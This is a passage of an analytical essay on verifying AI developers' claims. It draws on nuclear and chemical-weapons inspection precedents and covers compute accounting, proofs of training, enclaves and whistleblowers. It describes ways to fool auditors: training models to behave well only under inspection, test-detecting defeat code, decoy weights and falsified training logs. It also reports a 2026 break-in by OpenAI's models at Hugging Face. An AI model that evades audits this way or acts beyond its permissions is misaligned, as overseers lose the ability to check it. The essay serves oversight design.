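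Easy copying could also help the auditor. Contag and colleagues could search old engine software because the files had survived, and UNMOVIC recommends storing samples until more sensitive methods of analysis exist. An auditor who held a copy of the weights could likewise re-examine it years later with better tools, whatever the developer had done to its own copy. But developers are reluctant to hand over a copy because they fear theft.

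## Finding what was not declared

An audit usually begins with a declaration, in which the developer states what it has and does. The auditor has to find out whether the declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and complete (it leaves out nothing relevant). Correctness is easier to check because the auditor knows what to look at. In 1992 the IAEA showed that a North Korean declaration was incomplete, and its first evidence came from samples of material that North Korea itself had presented.

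### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring the required inspection agreement into force until April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA an Initial Report on its nuclear material. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts that the report listed several plants the agency had not officially known about. One, called a "radiochemical laboratory", was actually a plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. North Korea also showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, and said it had separated this in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods, and had no more.

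Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. Both contain evidence of how and when they were produced. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Some of those isotopes decay at known rates, so a laboratory can estimate when the separation took place. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should also match.

In July 1992 the results began to conflict with North Korea's declaration. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel. The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other, or the claim that the plutonium had been separated in a single operation. Fischer writes that the analyses pointed to several operations, which meant that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The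 samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

Waste from the other operations could have narrowed that down. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that were missing from the Initial Report and looked like ordinary nuclear waste stores. North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. IAEA officials briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. They later received information that it had another level below ground.

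North Korea refused to let IAEA inspectors return and take samples. It said the sites were military and the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military status did not exempt a site, and that its own analyses had already cast doubt on the declaration. Those analyses were important because the satellite images alone would have been one hostile government's accusation against another.

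In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection. It said it had never before used one at an undeclared site. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which voted to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily and in such disorder that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the programme but delayed access to the waste sites for at least five years. In Fischer's reading, the US government had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium there was.

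The IAEA had detected the omission within three months, but more than three years later it still could not measure it.

Until then, the agency's routine inspections had concentrated on material that states declared. According to an inspector's oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, the events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. It binds only the states that sign it. Those states must declare much more, including uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must let inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples there. A longer declaration is useful even if parts of it are false, because a state that lies about one item has to make the lie consistent with the rest.

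AI auditors could look for the same kind of mismatch. A developer might declare its chips, electricity use, training runs and models, and the auditor could check whether these are consistent with each other. But a developer can edit a training log, unlike the isotopes in a plutonium sample. It therefore makes sense to start with the quantities that are hardest to fake, which for AI are the chips and the power they draw.

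### Compute accounting

Compute accounting tests whether a developer's declared work explains what its chips could have done. It has four steps:

1. Count the chips.
2. Estimate how many operations they could have performed over some period.
3. Subtract the training runs and other work that the developer declared.
4. Investigate whatever is left.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed on average, a figure known as utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The capacity for the period is therefore

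100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

A hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about a third of this. The developer would have to explain what about 32,000 chips had been doing for three months, so an auditor should notice the gap.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, takes far less computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for any one token, and a token is a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 10¹⁰ tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.002% of the total. All 100,000 chips together would finish it in two and a half minutes, and 128 of them would need about 33 hours.

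No realistic audit could measure capacity accurately enough to notice the fine-tuning run. If true utilisation were 41% instead of 40%, the estimate would be off by 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a thousand times the size of the run. A 5% error could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model of the same size from scratch on 26 trillion tokens.

An auditor could use compute accounting to support a claim that the developer trained no other very large model on the chips covered, but the method is nearly useless for showing that nobody altered the declared model. Training a model to behave well under inspection, or stripping the safeguards from a copy, may take only a fine-tuning run, which uses comparatively little compute.

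### What could go wrong at each step

Two surveys of how countries could verify AI agreements discuss the practical difficulties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is mainly about countries checking each other, but notes that many of the methods would also work for domestic regulation of companies.

They would have inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but the host must be willing to let inspectors in. They prefer following chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a secret site may be hard to spot. A chip could also prove its location remotely by replying to servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But anyone who extracted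 the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

A dishonest developer has the most room to cheat in the subtraction. It could declare that a training run used 2 × 10²⁶ operations when the run needed only half that, and use the rest for something else. To catch this, a verifier would re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

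To investigate the remainder, an auditor has to work out what the chips were doing when no training run was declared. Much of the time they will have been answering customers' queries. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption and similar outside measurements could reliably distinguish this from training if the operator wants to mislead, although temporary access to the code would help. The distinction is also becoming less clear, because developers now do a lot of training by having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and generating those answers looks much the same as answering customers. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the initial large run, and accept that agreements may later have to cover other stages.

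One of their favoured proposals would prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. It would divide chips into groups with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and give 128 chips as an example of a group's size. But a group that size could do the fine-tuning run in a day and a half, by the arithmetic above, without using the slow links.

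The survey also describes a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work. It estimated that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips. Most of the mechanisms it covered still needed years of research.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw on published work and 18 expert interviews to arrange the options for verification into six layers. In their account, a verifier checking declared computing must confirm that the developer produced its models as claimed and that the models have the required properties. For undeclared computing, the verifier must show that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that no hidden data centres exist. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be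 enough to verify compliance on its own, so several together would provide redundancy.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from the declaration, with potentially the smallest margin of error | Depends on chip suppliers that the verifier may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing | Some features already common; their use for verification still unsolved |
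| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips | Suitable taps and the methods of analysis still under development |
| Sensors such as power meters, plus re-running of declared work | Computing that the declared runs do not explain | Code or data designed to fool the re-run | Technical problems unsolved; trusted data centres still to build |
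| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are | Ready to implement |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of any violation | Depends on how well people can lie | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, through human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Outsiders find the results hard to check | In use already, but only by states |

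The three hardware layers could give precise results, but Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around them until research advances substantially. The three layers that depend on people could start almost at once, but nobody knows how much they would catch.

All of this concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues chose that scope partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. It excludes the fine-tuning run in the example above. National intelligence is also of little use to a private auditor unless a government shares it, as the United States did with the IAEA.

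### Proofs of training

A proof of training could, in principle, reveal a small alteration to the declared model. The developer would record the starting weights, the code, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints at regular intervals throughout training. The auditor would pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and see whether the result matched the checkpoint at the end. An undisclosed round of fine-tuning would change the weights in a way that repeating the recorded training would not reproduce.

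The auditor would not have to repeat all of the training. Suppose the training record has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. An auditor who repeats 10 at random has only about a 10% chance of hitting a false one. Repeating 300, which takes 3% of the original computing, raises the chance to about 95%. But if the developer falsified only one interval, the same 300 checks would find it only 3% of the time. An auditor would do better to choose some intervals for a specific reason, such as an unusually large change in the weights.

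Proof of training has two serious technical problems. First, chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so honestly repeating a training run can produce slightly different weights. The auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a developer can try to hide changes inside it. Second, the developer may be able to construct a false record, with invented data or intermediate checkpoints that lead convincingly to the weights it wants to explain. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool such checks as an open research problem. As of July 2025, proof of training was a promising idea that an adversarial developer might still defeat.

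A sound proof would also cover only the model it describes, so it would not reveal whether the developer had cherry-picked that model from many candidates. Compute accounting might reveal the rejected candidates if each took a full training run, but not if they were fine-tuned variants of a single model.

### Suppliers and power companies

Everything in a proof of training comes from the developer. But AI developers have suppliers, as Iraq did, and they don't control those suppliers' sales records. Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and cloud companies know how much computing they rented out. An auditor could compare those figures with the developer's own count. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because chips obtained through a middleman or smuggler wouldn't appear in the sales records under the developer's name.

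Electricity use provides a second check on the number of chips. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. The 100,000 declared chips would then need 150 megawatts. If the power company's meter showed 200 megawatts, the equivalent of another 33,000 chips would be running at the site. The developer would find this hard to hide because the power company keeps the meter and sends the bills. However, private generators would weaken the check, and even a perfect reading shows only that machines were busy. To find out what they were doing, an auditor needs access to the machines or an account from somebody who was there.

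### Employees

Defectors revealed much of what outsiders learned about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and employees could do the same at an AI company. An engineer who saw colleagues tamper with a model could report it, even though a power meter would not detect it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know and whom they are loyal to. Their doubt seems justified for audits of a single model, because a small group could fine-tune it over a weekend.

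In one case, employees reportedly knew something that their company's official answer left out. METR and Redwood Research investigated the case, a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the letter says that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers write that OpenAI's 31 August answer to an earlier letter about its security did not mention these warnings, so that answer may have been incomplete even if everything in it was correct.

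Whistleblower programmes can offer protection, money or both. Protection means the company may not punish someone for a report made through an agreed channel. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, non-public channels, which also reduce the risk of exposing trade secrets. A bounty would help offset what an employee stands to lose, which may include valuable shares at a leading AI company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. A voluntary AI audit produces no penalties, so a bounty funded this way would need a regulator with the power to impose them.

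### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Some accounts state the accusation more precisely than the evidence allows. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's first report that the three researchers had allegedly passed confidential information to an unnamed outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said publicly that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the company described a pattern of misconduct but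 did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The link to METR comes from Korbak. He says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

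Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), again following the Wall Street Journal, reported that the inquiry began with a September press article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, reportedly with messages set to disappear. OpenAI had reason to be nervous about secrets because one of its engineers had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

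Greenblatt, the suspected recipient of the leak, was also one of the auditors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names him as one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises. He worked for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and was under contract to METR. OpenAI's complaint about sensitive information and Korbak's account of why he lost his job may concern some of the same conversations, although nothing public confirms this.

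The researchers gave their side in an open letter. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source of the Astra article and say the leak undermined their own work. They do not believe that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also has a separate explanation:

- Korbak says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
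- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had granted her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

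It is hard to tell which side is right, because OpenAI has not published what it thinks the three disclosed, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. If the messages have disappeared, the best evidence may be lost. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers.

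None of this shows that OpenAI was hiding anything from METR, but the dismissals could make future audits less informative even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Korbak and colleagues say that their former coworkers are now afraid to speak. That is their own impression, but an employee who knows of an undeclared model does have a reason to stay quiet, having just seen the company dismiss an auditor's main technical contact without publicly explaining which rule he broke. The letter asks OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The members of Congress asked the company to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. An auditor would need both before interviews begin, because a developer with something to hide can invoke the same confidentiality rules as one that is only protecting its trade secrets.

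## Managed access: inspecting without seeing everything

The diplomats who negotiated the 1993 ban on chemical weapons had the same problem with confidentiality. A chemical company has recipes that its competitors would pay for, and a military base has secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. But a government making nerve agents could object to inspectors on the same grounds. The treaty deals with this through managed access, in which the inspectors may enter but the host may cover some of what is there.

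The rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which is Part X of its Verification Annex. They apply when one member state suspects another of a violation and asks for an inspection at short notice. The host has several ways to protect its secrets:

- It may shroud equipment, stores and displays, which means putting a cover over them, and take sensitive papers out of offices.
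- It may log off computers and turn off instruments that display data.
- It may limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present. The inspectors then learn nothing else about what the plant makes.
- Instead of opening every building, it may ask the inspectors to pick a certain number or percentage to enter. The same can apply to the inside of a sensitive building.
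- In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

These measures can hide evidence as well as secrets. An analysis limited to listed chemicals won't report a new, unlisted agent. An inspector who goes in alone has no colleague to confirm or question what they saw.

The host's rights come with two duties. When it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the concern that prompted the inspection. It must also try to show that whatever it keeps covered is unrelated to that concern, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Under these rules, the Soviet hosts who cited quarantine to keep visitors out of the plague laboratories at Obolensk would have had to offer some other evidence of what the laboratories were for.

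The inspectors, for their part, must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

"Every reasonable effort" is a loose standard, and the host decides how far to lift a shroud. The duties are still useful because they put the burden on the host, who could otherwise end the matter by saying "that's confidential."

### What a random sample can find

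Random selection is the one measure whose cost the inspectors can calculate. Suppose a site has N buildings, D of them hold something illicit, and the inspectors enter n at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n buildings out of N, and C(N − D, n) of those choices include no illicit building. The chance of missing everything is therefore

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

If 2 of 40 buildings are illicit and inspectors enter 10, the chance that they miss both is (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or about 56%, so they have a 44% chance of entering at least one. Entering 20 buildings raises that chance to 76%, and to reach 95% they have to enter 31.

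In the same way, an AI auditor could sample a developer's training environments, which are automatically scored tasks on which a model practises. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and some reward the model for behaving well only under inspection. If 50 do, a random sample of 57 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 2 do, the auditor needs a sample of 777 for the same chance. As with falsified intervals in a training record, a modest sample can therefore rule out only a widespread problem, and nobody knows how few such environments a developer would need to train this behaviour.

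Checkpoints are a bit different, because each one builds on the earlier training. If the developer altered the model early on, the alteration probably affects many later checkpoints, and a small sample is likely to include some of them. But an alteration made in the last hour of training affects only the final checkpoint, so it makes sense for the auditor to examine that one every time and draw the others at random.

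The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they have only a 50% chance of recognising an illicit building, their chance of detecting a violation after entering 31 of the 40 buildings falls from 95% to 63%. Inspectors visited the Al Dawrah vaccine plant in Iraq for years and wrongly concluded that it was legitimate. Auditors are probably worse at recognising a doctored checkpoint than weapons inspectors are at recognising a weapons plant.

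The auditor has to choose the sample. If the host chooses it, the host can show the inspectors all 38 buildings that contain no violation, and they will have seen 95% of the site with no chance of finding one. The treaty therefore lets the inspectors choose which buildings to visit, and they can go straight to one if they have a tip about it.

In an AI audit, the developer must also be unable to change the items after the sample is drawn. Before the draw, it should therefore give the auditor a cryptographic hash of every item, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor then draws the sample and checks that each selected item matches its hash. This works only for items on the list, so an undeclared checkpoint cannot be selected.

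### What AI developers want to cover

A developer's most valuable secret is the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of letting outsiders in. It draws on consultations with 39 experts and was written for RUSI, a British security think tank, with support from Google. Three of the risks involve real secrets, since an outsider could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities or learn how to get round its safeguards. A fourth is that an outsider could tamper with the model. The other three are accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after the audit ends, which are ordinary security problems that other industries also have to manage.

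Developers also keep smaller details secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. Other secrets include how a company selects its training data, and an auditor who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions, because a developer could train a model on them. Chemical inspectors have less of this problem, since a chemical plant can't be trained to pass a test for the nerve agent VX. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect auditors' secrets especially badly.

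### The access levels proposed in January 2026

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels (ALs) to fill this gap. Unlike the AI Assurance Levels, these describe only what an evaluator receives, not how much confidence the result deserves.

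| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information provided | What could leak | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning or a version without safety training | System prompt; list of safeguards; bare statements about internal tests | Relatively little, although evaluators could misuse a version without safety training | Minor updates and low-risk models |
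| AL2, grey-box | Probabilities the model gives to each possible next token; some activations; fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | How the developer ran its tests; share of training data on sensitive topics | Details of the model's size and architecture | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; direct access to safety filters | Full test reports; detailed breakdown of training data | Possibly the weights themselves | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

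Gradients measure how much a small change in each number would change the output. They let an evaluator search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at prompts.

Access also includes the time evaluators are given. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

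Access to a model's internals seems to be especially valuable when the developer may be cheating. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer that sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and an auditing program to spot the substitutions. Access to internals was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most. When the auditor only had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing power mattered more.

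When the same researchers looked for lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, a single layer of activations gave most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. A developer might therefore be able to hide much of a model from the auditor without weakening some tests. But the layers that matter differ from test to test, so the auditor should choose which ones to inspect.

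### Secure rooms

A developer can give an auditor white-box access without handing over the weights. The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's office, as auditors in other industries do. Charnock and colleagues list the usual precautions, including escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file opened. In their paper on embedded assessments, they suggest that some developers may grant deeper access to evaluators who work on site. A developer can also offer a remote interface that runs particular analyses on its own servers and returns the results.

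Both arrangements protect the developer well. They are less useful to an auditor who suspects the developer, because the developer's computers run every test and the developer may be able to see every question. If a screen in a secure room displays a set of activations, the auditor must trust that they came from the model and not from a file the developer prepared in advance.

### How a secure enclave works

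A secure enclave addresses part of this problem by shielding the computation from whoever operates the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data.
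3. The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the result.
4. The developer and the auditor each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. Ideally they can build that software themselves from public code, so that they know what a fingerprint stands for.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

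This relies on the chip manufacturer and the machine's operator not colluding to break it, and on the software having no security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of enclaves that Meta built to process private messages. The reviewers found several flaws that compromised users' privacy, and Meta then fixed them. The reviewers warn that any input the chip doesn't measure can become a vulnerability.

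A developer may also want to hide the code that runs its model, in which case the auditor can't read everything it is asked to approve. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't leak the auditor's questions.

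That protects the questions, but the developer could still rig the answers. Without contacting the outside world, hidden code could use ordinary arithmetic to estimate whether a prompt looks like a test, and switch to a different set of weights if it does. The enclave would correctly certify that the approved code had run, but the auditor would have approved that code without being able to read it, and so without knowing that it contained a defeat device.

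### The architecture presented at ICML 2026

Most work on enclaves has focused on running prompts privately. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) describes how auditors could also examine a model's internals privately. The main parts of the design are an enclave that holds the model, an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that gives auditors a standard set of measurements without revealing the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits what information can leave.

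McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a similar design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, with examples of what the measurements might be. An auditor could copy activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, compute gradients, and track which parts of the model handle which inputs.

Limiting how much data can leave the enclave protects well against theft of the weights. At one byte per weight, a model with 744 billion weights takes up 744 gigabytes, so copying it out at 100 megabytes a day would take about 20 years. But a volume limit can't protect facts such as the number of layers, which fit into a few bytes. Protecting those facts also requires rules about what content can leave, and these rules could block evidence of a violation.

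The design offers three ways to divide trust between the parties, which is meant to encourage more developers to take part. In the system that Trask and colleagues used, the host's only special privilege is being able to turn the enclave off. That could still be a problem if the developer is the host, because it could cut an audit short and later blame a technical fault.

The enclave hardware is ready for production use, according to the ICML paper, but the measuring interface is still a design that somebody has to build and test.

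### What the pilots have shown

There have been three notable trials, and each tested a different part of the idea.

| Trial | Model | Did the evaluators examine internals? | Did both sides have real secrets at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | No | No |
| Pour Demain, on a platform made by the company Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Yes | No |
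| Google DeepMind with AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, run on a single chip | No | Yes |

The 2024 trial was useful in showing that a company and a government body could each approve or refuse a computation, but it was far from an audit. It took less than two hours and used five rows of data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) presents it under the heading of evaluating frontier models and says that Anthropic supplied the model while the British institute kept its biology questions private. But *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the trial, says that both the model and the dataset were public.

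Pour Demain's test is the best evidence that auditors could examine a very large model's internals inside an enclave. It used eight H200 chips and an interpretability tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for the platform's maker, report that the enclave made this analysis about 33% slower for GLM-5.1. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) gives a slowdown of 5–7% for a model of that size, but this seems to describe ordinary use without the interpretability tool.

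The gap comes from how the tool copies activations at each layer. A chip normally runs faster by replaying a recorded sequence of operations, but the tool has to turn this off to make its copies. That causes much more traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, all of which the enclave encrypts. Turning off the recording slows the model down a lot even without an enclave. For a second model in the test, a run took 0.445 seconds normally and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, nearly five times as long. Auditors could accept this slowdown because they aren't serving millions of customers.

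The tool runs on models with up to a trillion parameters, but according to *vLLM-Lens*, its developers' description, it covers only a small subset of interpretability techniques. It works on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to.

Google's pilot was the only one to protect a commercial model. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on topics such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the Singapore institute ran its own test on harmful content. Google's model ran on one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was probably at most about a tenth the size of GLM-5.1. The evaluators saw only its outputs, so they had only black-box access.

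Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code, some of which stayed proprietary because rebuilding the model's software from public components would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of the operating system. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training data, and the pilot seems well suited to that. Nothing suggests that Google exploited the pilot's weaknesses, but an adversarial developer could have used the uninspected code to change the answers.

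No trial has yet combined a frontier-scale commercial model, access to internals, and code that the auditor could check in full. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented. The remaining obstacles are partly technical, but Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck than computing costs.

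### Hiding a violation behind the cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect secrets but forbids it to use that right to hide a violation. Inspectors can't tell whether the host is obeying this rule, because the evidence would be among the things it has concealed.

AI developers have an especially good excuse for withholding information, because the secrets they most want to protect are often where a violation would be. For example, the data for the last stages of training contains much of what makes one company's model better than another's, so an honest developer will want to keep it confidential. But if a developer had trained its model to recognise audits, the examples it used would be in the same data, so the auditor can't learn much from a request for confidentiality alone.

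Under duties like those in the treaty, a developer that won't show the auditor its training data should offer another way to answer the question. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined have demonstrated a system that lets outsiders query a private training dataset without seeing the sensitive data. An auditor could use a similar system to count the examples that mention inspections or evaluations. The developer could also let one auditor read a few hundred entries that the auditor picked at random. Neither method would be conclusive, since a developer could disguise the examples or load a cleaned copy of the data. But a developer that refused both would be harder to believe.

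Some of the treaty's measures don't carry over to AI audits. For example, logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects business records and usually leaves the tanks and pipes open to view. In an AI audit, it would hide almost everything the auditor came to see.

### Which restrictions an auditor can accept

The auditor should mainly ask whether the developer could have hidden a violation in the material a restriction covers. If so, the auditor needs another way to find the violation.

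By this standard, an auditor can accept not having a copy of the weights if it can run its own analyses on them. However, it then can't re-examine the model years later with better tools. Keeping a sealed copy that neither side could open alone would solve this problem. The developer can also limit the volume of results, as long as the necessary evidence fits within the limit, and hide customer names, prices or unrelated research. It can probably keep much of its architecture confidential too, as long as the auditor chooses which activations to measure.

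Other restrictions make a clean result worthless as evidence against an adversarial developer:

- The developer chooses which checkpoints, layers or training environments the auditor examines.
- The developer can block a result after seeing it, or stop a test partway through, without the auditor being free to report this.
- The claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the auditor can test only the version with safeguards. A refusal to answer then looks much like an inability to answer.
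- The claim is about how the developer trained the model, and the last stages of training are off limits.
- Hidden code can affect the model's answers, and the auditor has no independent way to check them.
- The developer replaces evidence with its own word. METR once received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful from an honest developer, but a dishonest one would say the same.

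These restrictions weaken a positive finding much less. If an auditor sees only a tenth of a developer's training environments and one of them rewards deception, that is still evidence of a problem, whatever the other nine-tenths contain. So an audit under heavy restrictions may still be worth doing, but the auditor should not issue a clean report.

An auditor who can run any analysis on the weights but never sees them can't recognise them. A developer could therefore load a decoy model into the enclave and let the auditor examine every layer of it.

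## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

Nuclear inspectors would face the same problem under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads. They would have to tell a real warhead from a decoy, but no country wants foreigners to learn how its warheads work. Treaties between the United States and Russia have avoided the issue by counting missiles, submarines and bombers and assigning an agreed number of warheads to each, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Governments have studied ways to inspect the warheads themselves since the 1960s, but no treaty has used any of them.

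### Real and fake weapons in 1967

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a trial in which four American plants took apart 40 real weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. The inspectors, nearly all active-duty military officers, had to tell the real weapons from the fakes.

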